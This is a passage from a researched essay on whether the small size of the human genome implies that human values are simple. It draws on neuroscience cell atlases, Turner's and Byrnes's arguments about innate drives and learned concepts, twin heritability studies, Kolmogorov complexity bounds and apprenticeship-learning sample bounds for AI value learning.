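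Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region has to learn its contents, regardless of when it evolved. His division resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both the cortex and the hypothalamus, and he thinks both subsystems have grown more elaborate since.

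### Counting kinds of neuron

If Byrnes is right, the two subsystems should be built differently. A learning system can grow by copying the same parts, whereas a set of separate innate rules should need many specialized parts. Researchers can now check this by measuring which genes are active in individual cells and grouping cells with similar patterns.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, analyzed about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the mouse brain. They found 4,998 groups of cells, 97% of them neuronal. The midbrain had the greatest variety of cells, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla (the rest of the brainstem). The cortex contains far more neurons than the hypothalamus but less variety.

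Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this pattern with the two-subsystem account. They argue that the number of neurons in learning regions can increase enormously while the number of types hardly changes, whereas in steering regions the number of types rises quickly as the number of neurons rises. As an example of what a steering circuit has to handle, they give swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, with adjustments for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach.

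Chen and Macosko's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support for Byrnes, whom they thank for the concept and for help with the writing. Both also worked on the mouse atlas they interpret. The atlas does not depend on the theory, however, so the variety of cells in these regions still needs an explanation.

Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the human brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cerebral cortex. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes a survey in which researchers sorted more than three million nuclei from three donors into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. They found high diversity among neurons of the midbrain and of the hindbrain, which includes the pons, medulla and cerebellum. In a related study covered by The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell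 types revealed*, researchers found the same 24 major cell types, in different proportions, in all eight areas of the cortex they sampled.

The human data therefore agree with the mouse data about which regions are most varied, but less so about the details. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* identifies 452 cell types and finds that neurons are generally similar in humans and mice, with some notable exceptions. *From identity to function*, from the same project, examines three parts of the hypothalamus and finds that a third of the neuron clusters with good data from both species are specific to humans. Chen and Macosko compare the number of neurons with the number of neuron types in mice, so their exact scaling laws may not hold for people.

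A second mouse atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023), found 5,322 clusters. There were more types in the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, than in the upper part, which includes the cortex, but those in the lower part were more closely related to one another. A simple count therefore exaggerates the variety in the lower brain, because it gives two nearly identical types the same weight as two very different ones.

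The brainstem also regulates heartbeat and breathing, so many of its specialized neurons probably have little to do with what anyone wants. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, which is not really a value. The atlases are consistent with the idea that innate circuits are concentrated in these regions, but they do not show how many of those circuits supply motives.

### How long is a description of the drives?

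Nobody has measured the information in human drives. Byrnes has guessed, with low confidence, that a reasonably comprehensive description of the human hypothalamus in pseudocode (an informal program outline for people to read) would take a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. One of his reasons is the small number of human genes.

At 5,000 lines of 40 characters, the description would have 200,000 characters. At one byte per character, that is 200 kilobytes (kB), or 1.6 million bits, before compression. The constrained DNA in the human genome could hold about 400 copies of it.

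This conversion is less informative than it looks because Byrnes's illustrative pseudocode relies on its reader's knowledge. One line emits a hunger sensation, and another increases the reward for eating. A human reader understands hunger and eating, but a computer would need both defined in terms of signals from the stomach, mouth and blood, and reward defined in terms of changes to other neurons. The 200 kB is therefore a conditional length, and the background information y that it assumes includes much of what a neuroscientist knows.

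The estimate also covers only the hypothalamus, which is about 0.3% of the brain's volume. It leaves out the brainstem's innate detectors and the cortex's learning rules, both of which are among the value generators. Byrnes himself acknowledges that the circuits behind social drives may be "a frightfully complicated mess".

Cell types are no easier to convert into bits. In the mouse atlas, a median of three genes is enough to distinguish a type from all the others. Choosing three genes from 20,000 takes about 40 bits, so a list of labels for all 4,998 types would take about 25 kB. A reader could use that list to find each type in a mouse brain, but it would omit what the cells do and how they connect.

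The number of types found also depends partly on the method. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* follows one family of cortical neurons through a series of studies. An early large study found three types, a later one found six, and the number kept doubling or tripling from one study to the next as researchers sequenced more cells in more detail.

Even a reliable count of cell types could mislead us about how much genetic information they require, because a few genes can specify many types. Thirteen genes that are each either on or off have 8,192 possible combinations, more than the number of clusters in either mouse atlas. Yao and colleagues report that combinations of transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes, define cell types throughout the brain. *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?* considers whether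 a neuron's position in the developing brain could account for much of the variety. If it could, a few chemical gradients might produce thousands of types, just as a short list of streets and avenues produces thousands of corners.

| What is counted | Size | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 130 regions of the hypothalamus (65 on each side) connect to which | 2 kB | What the regions do, and the strength of each connection |
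| Gene labels for all cell types in the mouse atlas of Langlieb and colleagues | 25 kB | Function and wiring |
| Byrnes's pseudocode for the hypothalamus, at 5,000 lines | 200 kB | The brainstem, the learning rules and the meaning of the terms |
| Kurzweil's estimate for the design of the brain | 25 MB | A way to separate drives from everything else |
| All DNA constrained across mammals, at 2 bits per base | 83 MB | Recently evolved functions and the contents of the egg |

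The top row comes from a 2019 map by the neuroanatomist Larry Swanson and colleagues. The map has 16,770 possible connections, so it takes at most 16,770 bits to describe.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because each assumes a different reader. The constrained DNA is the closest thing to an upper bound, though it covers the whole body, not just the brain, and there is no comparable lower bound. A few hundred kilobytes is a reasonable guess for a description that a well-informed person could follow. A description that assumed less knowledge would be longer by an unknown amount.

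### What the division may miss

The 200 kB estimate assumes that innate information about motives is concentrated in the steering subsystem. Byrnes and Shuvaev et al. disagree about whether innate knowledge and learning share a network, which affects this assumption. In the genomic bottleneck experiments, a single network starts with useful weights and then improves them by learning. Byrnes argues instead that the brain has two pathways, one innate and one that learns from scratch. He cites fruit flies, in which smell signals go both to a center for learning and to another that produces innate reactions.

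The human cortex is not uniform at birth, and some of its organization needs very little experience. Rat pups form "place cells", neurons that respond to particular locations, the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to build such a map is innate, though the pups have to learn the locations. In people, *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* compares nine regions of the cortex from six donors and traces differences among the regions to the control of gene activity.

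Chen and Macosko treat these regional differences as adjustments to a common learning system. That may be right, and such adjustments need not take many bits. Recording the proportions of 24 cell types in eight areas, each to one part in a thousand, would take about 240 bytes. But an adjustment that takes few bits can strongly affect what someone learns to care about, and a description of the hypothalamus would not include it.

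The steering subsystem's circuits also change with puberty, body fat and social dominance, and the balance among an animal's drives changes with them. Chen and Macosko compare this to a program that updates a variable while its code stays the same. The comparison works well for hunger, where the brain has to track a few quantities such as fat reserves. If steering circuits also stored detailed memories, the subsystems would be much harder to tell apart, and the genome would explain less about an adult's drives.

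Evolutionary psychologists raise a different problem, which is that there may be a great many innate mechanisms. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that natural selection equipped the mind with specialized programs for tasks such as choosing mates, detecting cheats and avoiding infection. One of their reasons is that a general learner could not discover some of the relevant facts in time. Anyone who found out by trial and error that children of close relatives are more likely to be unhealthy would learn it too late to make much use of it, so an aversion to sex with siblings has to come from something other than trial and error.

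The cell atlases give this view some support, because Chen and Macosko describe the steering regions as hundreds of small circuits for particular problems. They give less support for specialized reasoning programs in the cortex, where the same cell types recur across areas. Similar cells could still do different jobs if their inputs and connections differed, so the atlases cannot rule out such programs.

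If humans have many specialized instincts, Byrnes's estimate is far too low, but the instincts would still fit easily within the genome. Suppose there are 1,000 specialized mechanisms and each takes 100 lines of pseudocode. At 40 characters a line, the total is 4 MB, which is 20 times the estimate for the hypothalamus and about 5% of the capacity of the constrained DNA.

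## Whether genes can specify values about learned concepts

Even a genome with room for thousands of instincts might be unable to make anyone afraid of death. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that the genome lacks access to the learned concept of death, and that more DNA would not change this.

### The inaccessibility argument

Turner's reasoning has four steps:

1. People learn the concept of death. No newborn has it, and young children often take death for a long sleep or a journey.
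2. The learned concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and which neurons take part differs from one person to the next.
3. Genes can wire a reaction to particular neurons only if those neurons turn up in a predictable place.
4. So genes cannot build a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about death. They therefore cannot attach fear directly to the thought.

He infers the same about thoughts of seeking power, cheating on a partner, falling for a swindle or meeting someone of higher status. If he is right, human genes hard-code learning rules and reactions to what the senses can detect, and very little about anything more abstract.

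Unlike the limits that come from counting bases, this one would remain however large the genome was. A vast genome could list every neuron in the cortex, but it could not specify which one would represent a learned concept, because that differs between people and depends on what happens to each of them after conception.

Turner makes an exception for the senses, because the nerve cells that lead out of the retina are in a predictable place. Genes could therefore build a detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. He also accepts that genes shape every adult concept indirectly, much as engineers shape what a neural network learns by choosing its design and training data, without knowing where in the network any concept will end up.

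The second step is the most open to challenge, because the concept of a person might form in roughly the same part of everyone's brain, and genes could connect a circuit to that location. Turner responds that in people blind from birth, much of the visual cortex is used for other functions, so a circuit that relied on the usual location would probably fail to connect to the concept. Yet blind people care about others as much as sighted people do.

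Some cortical regions do have similar locations in different people, however. In 2020 a team at MIT reported that when people blind from birth explored 3D-printed faces by touch, they used part of the cortical region that sighted people use to recognize faces. Byrnes allows that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimeter. But a cubic millimeter of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and the neurons next to those that store the concept may have nothing to do with death. A circuit that monitored a whole region might respond to a broad category such as faces, but it could hardly pick out a specific thought, such as that a friend is lying.

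Turner first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way around the problem. He raised this to about 8% for several interesting mental events after talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3% after reading 1950s criticisms of the idea of instinct. These estimates are personal judgements and concern only direct access.

### Finding a concept without its address

Several critics replied that genes do not need to specify where in the brain a learned concept will be stored if they can supply a test for finding it. In one critic's deliberately silly example, the genome could encode a handful of pictures of trees and, once the child had learned about trees, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded most strongly to the pictures.

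Such a test need not take much information. 34 ideal yes-or-no questions, each ruling out half of the remaining neurons, could single out any one of the ten billion in the cortex. The difficulty is mechanical, because no known process in the brain inspects billions of neurons one at a time and then grows a fiber to the one that passes.

Learning can do something similar with all the candidates at once. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that each learn to predict one innate reaction, such as fear, goosebumps or salivation, from the cortex's current activity. When the steering subsystem produces the real reaction, it also sends the correct answer to the assessor, which adjusts its connections to predict better next time.

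A simple learning rule shows why this avoids Turner's obstacle. Let xᵢ be the activity of cortical neuron i, and wᵢ the strength of its connection to the assessor. The assessor's prediction is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and after the reaction y occurs, or fails to occur, each connection changes by

Δwᵢ = η(y − ŷ)xᵢ

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose a wasp stings a boy. Pain is an innate trigger for fear, so y is 1, while the prediction was 0. Every connection from a neuron that was active at that moment gets stronger, including those from the neurons that represent wasps. After a few such events he feels uneasy at the thought of wasps, before one appears.

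The rule is not specific to wasps or to the neurons that represent them. Different neurons would represent wasps in his sister's brain, and the same rule would work for those. Genes have to specify the reaction, the rule and a broad bundle of connections from the cortex, and these can be the same in everyone.

The drawback is that an assessor learns whatever predicts the reaction in one person's life, which may not be what mattered for survival. Imprinting in birds works in much the same way and can go wrong similarly. A newly hatched chick learns to follow a large moving object nearby, which is normally its mother, but people have got young birds to follow humans and even aircraft.

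Experiments on chicks also show that innate and learned preferences can depend on different parts of the brain. When Gabriel Horn and Mark Johnson damaged a small region of the forebrain, the chicks no longer learned to prefer a particular object, but they still developed a preference for things shaped like a hen's head and neck.

Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope accept that imprinting occurs, but they do not think it answers the argument, because a chick's innate detector responds to something the chick can see. Turner says he gets stuck whenever he tries to think of a detector for cheating. Anger cannot be the detector, because something must already have recognized the cheating to make the person angry.

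One critic answers that the cortex receives signals about the state of the body as well as the outside world, so it learns its concepts partly by predicting bodily states. Animals regulated hunger, mating and responses to danger long before they had a cortex. Imagining a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, for example, can set off the chemistry of fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older systems, but he asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. The example shows that thoughts can trigger the body's fear response, but not that genes determine which thoughts do so.

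### Fear of snakes, from trigger to concept

Fear of snakes is a good test of the indirect route because researchers have studied several of its stages in animals. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory usually show little fear the first time they see a snake. The psychologist Susan Mineka and her colleagues let such monkeys watch wild-raised monkeys react to snakes with alarm. Most of the observers quickly became afraid too and were still afraid three months later.

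Mineka and Michael Cook then edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey appeared to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version learned to fear toy snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not learn to fear flowers. Something innate makes it easier for monkeys to connect snake-like shapes with fear, although they needed to see another monkey's fear first. The bias may lie in attention. If snake-like shapes hold a monkey's gaze, the monkey is more likely to be looking at them and thinking about them when it becomes afraid.

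The next stage is learning to predict the reaction. Rats that hear a tone before each electric shock soon freeze at the tone, and damage to the amygdala largely prevents this. Byrnes places some of his Thought Assessors in the amygdala, so this part of his proposal has the best experimental support.

An adult's fear of snakes extends to things that look nothing like a snake, so someone may cancel a hike after reading about vipers in the area. Psychologists have shown in the laboratory that language can carry fear. Volunteers are told that they may receive a shock when a colored square appears, and they sweat when they see the square even if they never receive one. It is less certain that a learned predictor of the kind Byrnes describes links the word "viper" to the innate reaction, since other arrangements of the same brain regions might produce the same behavior.

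Social emotions are much harder. In the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes asks how the brain activity that represents "someone is insulting me" could trigger an innate reaction when that representation is entirely learned. He calls this a symbol grounding problem because the brain has to connect unlabeled learned concepts to innate reactions.

His answer starts with the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals directly from the eyes and could contain crude detectors for other people. When these detect something, the brainstem draws attention to it and changes the rate of learning, while the amygdala learns which cortical activity goes with the detectors' signal. Such detectors are plausible in humans, since newborn babies turn further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one.

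Shame might develop from a child's innate reaction to an angry face or to someone turning away. An assessor would learn what tends to come before that reaction, and decades later the adult would feel ashamed at the thought of colleagues finding out about an unpaid debt. Nearly every step here is conjecture. In an online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he subtitles "a sketch", Byrnes says he would like an account in readable pseudocode that fits everyday behavior, evolution and known brain circuits.

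### Do motives need innate concepts?

Turner and Byrnes ask how a drive could come to target learned concepts. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that some concepts must come with the drive.

Their argument relies on David Hume's claim that facts about how things are do not, by themselves, imply how things ought to be. A human baby's parents want to protect it, while a leopard wants to eat it. The parents and the leopard can see the same baby, so the difference in how they value it must come from them. A general-purpose learner could study the baby forever without discovering that it was precious. So the brain needs some innate values from which it can derive others.

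A preference for avoiding snakes has no effect unless the brain can tell which things are snakes. Tooby and colleagues count whatever identifies snakes as a concept of a snake, even if it is only a bare outline of the adult one. They think there must be many such concepts, because motives differ too much to share one standard for judging things. They illustrate this with an imagined program that chooses food for its kindness and friends for their flavor.

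This conflicts with Turner much less than it seems to. Tooby and colleagues expect evolution to use "minimal sufficient specification", the simplest machinery that can recognize the right objects by some constant feature. An adult's concepts of male and female are very rich, but the developing circuit for sexual attraction might, in principle, need only a cue that separates the sexes, one bit for which sex is which, and one bit for which sex attracts, since experience can fill in the rest.

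Such a skeletal concept is close to the sensory detectors that Turner allows. Tooby and colleagues also use "innate" broadly, for anything that develops reliably across a species' normal range of environments, so a concept that every child learns could qualify. Turner asks the narrower question of whether genes can wire a reaction to a concept before a person has learned it.

Researchers still disagree about how many detectors there are and how elaborate they must be. Tooby and colleagues point out that children in American cities often fear snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely fear cars, stoves or stairs, which do injure children. A learner with no innate bias should do the reverse. This is good evidence for some bias, but it doesn't settle how strong the bias is, because children also hear frightening stories about snakes and ride safely in cars every week.

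They also argue that children cannot simply absorb values from those around them. Many teenagers at religious schools want sex before marriage despite years of teaching against it. This is a strong objection to the idea that children are blank slates, but weaker evidence for innate concepts, because a simple drive combined with learning could lead to the same desire.

Jealousy is a harder case for Turner. Tooby and colleagues think that it requires an innate way of identifying a sexual rival, and rivals have no distinctive shape or smell. One of Turner's critics suggests that the brain might identify a rival in two stages. Attraction would first fix a person's attention on someone, and innate detectors for eye contact, laughter and touch would then respond when the object of that attraction showed interest in another person. If this is right, a few crude detectors could identify a subtle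 social relationship, but nobody has traced a neural circuit that does this.

### Attitudes that run in families

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory, Turner and Pope's account in which adult values grow out of simple innate rewards through learning. He called it a relatively "blank slate" theory and argued that it conflicts with findings on heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences.

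Most of those findings come from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in some attitude, and both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, genes presumably account for the gap. In the simplest version, with r standing for the correlation between twins,

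heritability = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal).

Correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 give a heritability of 40%. The same method attributes 10% of the differences to the environment that twins share, and the remaining 50% to experiences they do not share and to measurement error.

Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. They grouped the values into two opposing pairs: concern for others versus self-advancement, and openness to change versus tradition and security. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The family environment usually had a weaker effect, and experiences that twins did not share contributed to every value. The range excludes nonsignificant estimates, so its midpoint would probably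 overstate the heritability of a typical value.

Miller collected similar results for many other traits. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and cited studies that found genetic influence on religiosity, moral intuitions, vegetarianism and voting. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits from 2,748 twin papers found an average heritability of 49%. He also noted that the heritability of many traits grows with age, rising for intelligence from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else.

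Miller's other argument relies on a misreading of Turner. He thought Turner meant that the genome would have to scan an adult trait to encode it, and replied that evolution could then never have produced a spine. Pope answered that the problem arises inside a living brain, where an inherited circuit has to respond to a concept that forms later. The cells that make a spine arise in predictable places during development, but the neurons that represent death do not.

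Pope did not see the heritability figures as a problem, because he had expected genes to explain about half the differences in values. He saw no reason for reward circuits to be identical in everyone. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selecting the friendliest animals in each generation, which worked only because foxes inherit differences in how they respond to people.

Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, explained why heritability rises with age by imagining a girl called Alice whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. If a sheltered childhood keeps her from encountering such ideas, she will not be an authoritarian child. As an adult she chooses her own friends and reading, so she is more likely to find ideas that suit her. Her identical twin, with the same innate rewards, may make similar choices even in another city. Some innate rewards also change on a biological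 schedule, as sexual desire does at puberty. This explanation does not require genes for authoritarianism, but Byrnes says he does not know what kind of innate reward would make authoritarian ideas appealing.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is a ratio of variances:

h² = (variance that goes with genetic differences) / (total variance)

Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people, so anything everyone shares adds nothing to either part of the fraction. Nearly everyone inherits genes for ten fingers, and most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. The number of fingers therefore has a heritability near zero, even though genes direct the growth of hands. Similarly, a love of one's children could be entirely innate and have no heritability if every parent had it equally.

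A heritable attitude also doesn't have to be specified in the genome. A 2012 twin study that Miller himself took part in found that the time people spent talking and texting on mobile phones was partly heritable. Mobile phones are too recent for evolution to have produced genes for texting. People who inherit a sociable temperament probably text more, and would have written more letters a century ago. Genes could influence voting or vegetarianism in the same indirect way, through traits such as anxiety, disgust or a liking for novelty.

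Heritability also depends on who is in the study. Suppose people in two countries rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 10. In each country the variance is 1, half of it genetic, so heritability is 50%. Different schools and laws have made the average 3 in one country and 7 in the other. If a researcher pools equal numbers from both, the total variance is 5 (1 within each country plus 4 from the gap between the averages). The genetic part is still 0.5, so heritability is now 10%, although no one's genes or opinions have changed.

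Twin studies usually take place within one country, where everyone is exposed to many of the same laws, media and customs. Those influences may matter a great deal and still add nothing to the "shared environment" effect that the studies report. Miller treated a small shared-environment effect as evidence against the influence of culture as well as family, which goes beyond what the figure can show.

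Cultural transmission can also be mistaken for genetic inheritance. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if parents pass on a trait culturally in the same pattern as genes, the two cannot be told apart without data on families separated by adoption or fostering. This is a reason to treat a heritability figure such as 40% for political values as rough, though it does not make every estimate wrong.

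Even a perfectly accurate estimate corresponds to very little information. If scores on an attitude follow a bell curve, and genetic and environmental influences are independent and simply add up, the mutual information between a person's genes and their score is

I = −½ log₂(1 − h²).

At a heritability of 40%, a complete reading of someone's DNA could reveal at most about 0.37 bits about where they stand on the scale compared with their neighbors. Across the range of heritabilities that Twito and Knafo-Noam report, this maximum runs from 0.2 to 1.4 bits for each value. No twin study measures how much information it takes to specify the attitude itself, such as what obedience is and whom one should obey.

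## Whether a small genome makes values simple

Heritability measures differences between people, so it cannot settle the genome argument's conclusion that human values as a whole contain few bits. Even if the genome devoted only a megabyte to motives, an adult's values could take far more than a megabyte to describe, because other things besides DNA shape an adult.

### What the genome bounds

Let V be one adult's values, G the genome, E the experience that affected those values, and D the accidents of development that affected them, such as which of several equally good partners a nerve fiber happened to reach. Someone with unlimited computing power who had G, E and D could simulate the person's life and read V off the result. The shortest program for V is therefore no longer than programs for the three inputs plus the simulator:

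K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E|G) + K(D|G,E) + c

The constant c covers the simulator, the laws of chemistry and a rule for reading values off a finished brain. It is the same for every person, but it may not be small, since nobody has written down such a rule. E includes everything that reaches the child from outside the genome, from the contents of the egg to the local language.

K(E|G) measures only the information in experience that the genome doesn't predict. Anyone who could fully interpret a human genome would know that human mothers produce milk, so the taste of milk adds almost nothing to K(E|G). Hearing Portuguese adds more, because the genome doesn't indicate which language a particular child will hear.

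The genome alone bounds V only if the experience and chance terms are negligible, and we can't infer from its size whether they are. A smaller genome lowers the first term but doesn't limit the other two.

The size of the genome G does limit how much information it can share with a person's values V. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the relevant measure, I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), a version of mutual information defined for two individual objects without probabilities. I(G : V) cannot exceed K(G) by more than a constant. So human values contain at most N bits of genetic information, though their total information could be greater.

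A large E doesn't prove that values are complex either, because the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, a woman could live through eighty eventful years and end up wanting only quiet.

### A thousand customs

A hypothetical species has a single innate drive, to favor the customs one grew up with. Written as a 40-character line of pseudocode, the drive takes 320 bits. Each child encounters a thousand customs, such as those for funerals, greetings and fast days. For each custom, people in the child's valley have come to follow one of 1,024 possible versions, independently of the other customs.

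Picking out one version of a custom takes 10 bits, so specifying all thousand customs takes 10,000. Hardly any such set has a much shorter description, by Grünwald and Vitányi's counting argument. So in nearly every valley, an adult's values take about thirty times as many bits to describe as the drive that produced them. If people in the valley adopt another thousand customs, the description of their values doubles in length, while their genome stays the same.

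One could object that these adults have only one value, doing as their people do, and that the customs are just facts about where they live. Emigration would test this. If a woman moves to the next valley and adopts its funeral customs without regret, the objection is right. If she still wants her mother buried in the old way, and would be sorry to hear that the old way had died out, then she cares about the custom itself, and knowing that she wants to do as her people do is not enough to tell us what she wants.

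Real customs, unlike those in the example, are not independent. A religion may set the diet, the calendar and the funerals together. If all thousand customs followed from 50 separate choices, they would take 500 bits to describe, plus the bits needed to state the links. The example proves that a short generator can produce values that take many bits to describe, but not that human values do.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that people are rather like this imaginary species. It describes human values as mainly linguistic concepts that the cortex learns mostly from language and that become tied to behavior partly through association with basic rewards. If so, much of V comes from E. By its own account, the essay is speculation well ahead of the neuroscience and almost certainly wrong in many respects, so it is only a reason to doubt that the experience term is negligible.

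### Values and value generators

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that human values take a long description even though what generates them takes a short one. His recorded lecture *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* includes a rough estimate of how complex human values are. According to one listener's summary, the genome is small, so whatever generates human values and can't be learned from the environment is no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector. The listener asked how this could be compatible with complexity of value.

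Wentworth agreed that human values are not algorithmically simple, but answered that simple generators can turn a lot of data from the world into values. If researchers worked out the generators, they could give an AI data similar to what people grow up with. The AI should then arrive at human values, within the ordinary variation among people from similar environments.

In terms of the bound, Wentworth supplies E as data. He does not need to record D, because any typical person's values will do. That leaves K(V|E), which the genome does limit, apart from chance and the constant. His argument does not contradict Yudkowsky's thesis, which rules out supplying such data.

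Another participant asked why the generators of human values should be limited to genes. People in the Stone Age had values very different from modern ones, and most people would want an AI to learn more than their genes contain. The participant granted that it would help to know which genes matter, but doubted that an AI could usefully raise simulated children from them, because it would still have to choose among the conflicting values that resulted.

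A third commenter thought that a human raised without culture might not even be generally intelligent, let alone share our values. Wentworth found this plausible but said it changed little, because culture is part of the environment and the data would just have to come from the culture whose values one wanted.

His answer is correct as accounting, but he concedes that the total doesn't depend on where one draws the line between the generators and the environment. A bit moved from the first to the second still has to come from somewhere. Drawing the line is useful if the information on one side is easy to get. An AI builder might therefore separate what existing records contain from what they lack, which need not match the division between genes and environment. For example, books describe the fear of snakes at length even though it is partly innate, while libraries convey little of what being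 held as a baby, which is part of the environment, does to a child.

Wentworth's estimate also excludes genes for "mere biology", on the principle that an AI doesn't need anything humans share with plants. One commenter objected that thyroid disorders change people's moods and so the values they express. Someone who saw ultraviolet light, felt no pain or got through adolescence in two days would probably also want different things. This is a fair criticism of the genome argument's third premise, that only a fraction of the genome concerns motives, but accounting for such effects need not add many bits. The thyroid gland affects mood through the levels of a few hormones, and a description of someone's motives could state those levels without explaining how to build the gland.

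### Simulating people from their genomes

The LessWrong essay that derives human values by simulating whole societies treats experience (E) differently than Wentworth does. Its simulated people talk, quarrel and bring up children, so the simulation produces E without anyone having to supply it. Because the simulated societies would invent their own languages and gods, the essay claims a bound of roughly the genome's size only for values that don't depend on social context. These are the values of the species, and one would find them by looking for what the simulated societies have in common.

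A genome alone isn't enough to start the simulation, because it produces a newborn, and a newborn needs adults. Whoever ran the simulation would have to supply the first generation of parents, and real parents have learned a great deal that isn't in the genome. Crude artificial nurses might be enough, and their influence might fade over the generations, but nobody knows how much of it would last.

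To prove that the simulation is possible in principle, the essay assumes a quantum computer that can follow every atom in a human body, and then enough computing power for entire societies. It acknowledges that this may be beyond even an AI that has recently improved itself far past human ability.

The essay drops the assumption of unlimited computing for its practical range of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes. This range is an estimate of how much an AI would need to know about people at the start to keep learning about them without doing terrible harm, not an estimate of V. The essay suggests that a finished model of human values, in any usable format, "might be truly vast".

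With unlimited computing power, almost everything has a short description. The known laws of physics fit on a page or two. If the universe also began in a simple state, a short program could simulate it until it contained every genome and every childhood. A reply to *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* concludes that a few bits would be enough to work out human values with infinite computing power, because simple physical laws generated both the brain's rewards and the data it learned from.

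Given a running simulation of the universe, a short address is enough to pick out any object in it. The observable universe contains around 10²⁴⁶ combinations of place and moment, even at the smallest scale physicists consider meaningful, so an address takes only about 820 bits. If this makes values simple, it also makes the genome, the London telephone directory and every novel simple.

Chance could block this shortcut. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the laws leave many events undetermined, and a program that reproduced our history would have to list the outcomes of the important ones. These may include mutations, which would restore the genome's bits, and accidents in people's lives, which would restore bits to E and D. Whether or not chance matters, there is no special reason to treat the genome as the limit.

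A more useful measure limits running time. Mathematicians write Kᵗ(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. As t falls, this length stays the same or rises.

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play chess, shows how large the difference can be. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but Byrnes estimates that its learned judgements about which positions are good contain millions of bits. Because AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, the rules of chess, the learning method and a starting number for the random choices are enough to regenerate all its experience. With unlimited time, a fairly short program could therefore reproduce every judgement, but using the judgements without repeating the training requires the millions of bits. A child's values are harder to reproduce, because much of the child's experience comes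 from other people and no equivalent of the rules of chess would regenerate that experience.

### Few dimensions and long descriptions

Gunnar_Zarncke's bottleneck essay, posted in January 2026, argues for a different kind of simplicity. It proposes that evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels, so that a tiny genetic change could adjust behavior locally. If people's choices depend on only about ten quantities, an observer might be able to infer those quantities from behavior. The essay concludes that "we are doomed" if choices depend on a thousand.

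The calculation uses a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered a machine that watches an expert, such as a driver, and tries to do as well. The machine knows k relevant features of each situation, such as whether the car has just hit another one, but not how much weight the driver gives to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine's total reward will fall short of the expert's by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

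m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

Here γ sets how much future rewards count, and the machine in effect looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The essay sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Looking ahead | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

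These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear, because the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, and fewer might also be enough. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, later proved a bound that grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of features. Under their bound, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number that is enough by about 1.8, compared with 177 under the older formula. They believe their analysis also covers Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

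The essay also wrongly calls ε = 0.1 a tolerance of 10%. Total reward in this setting can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the longer horizon, so an ε of 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. Allowing a shortfall of 10% of the maximum cuts the requirement for 1,000 features from 21 billion demonstrations to about 2.1 million.

Even a correct count would leave out the information needed to recognize the features, because Abbeel and Ng assume that the machine can already recognize each one. That assumption is reasonable for a collision, but how to recognize a feature such as fairness may be most of what the machine has to learn.

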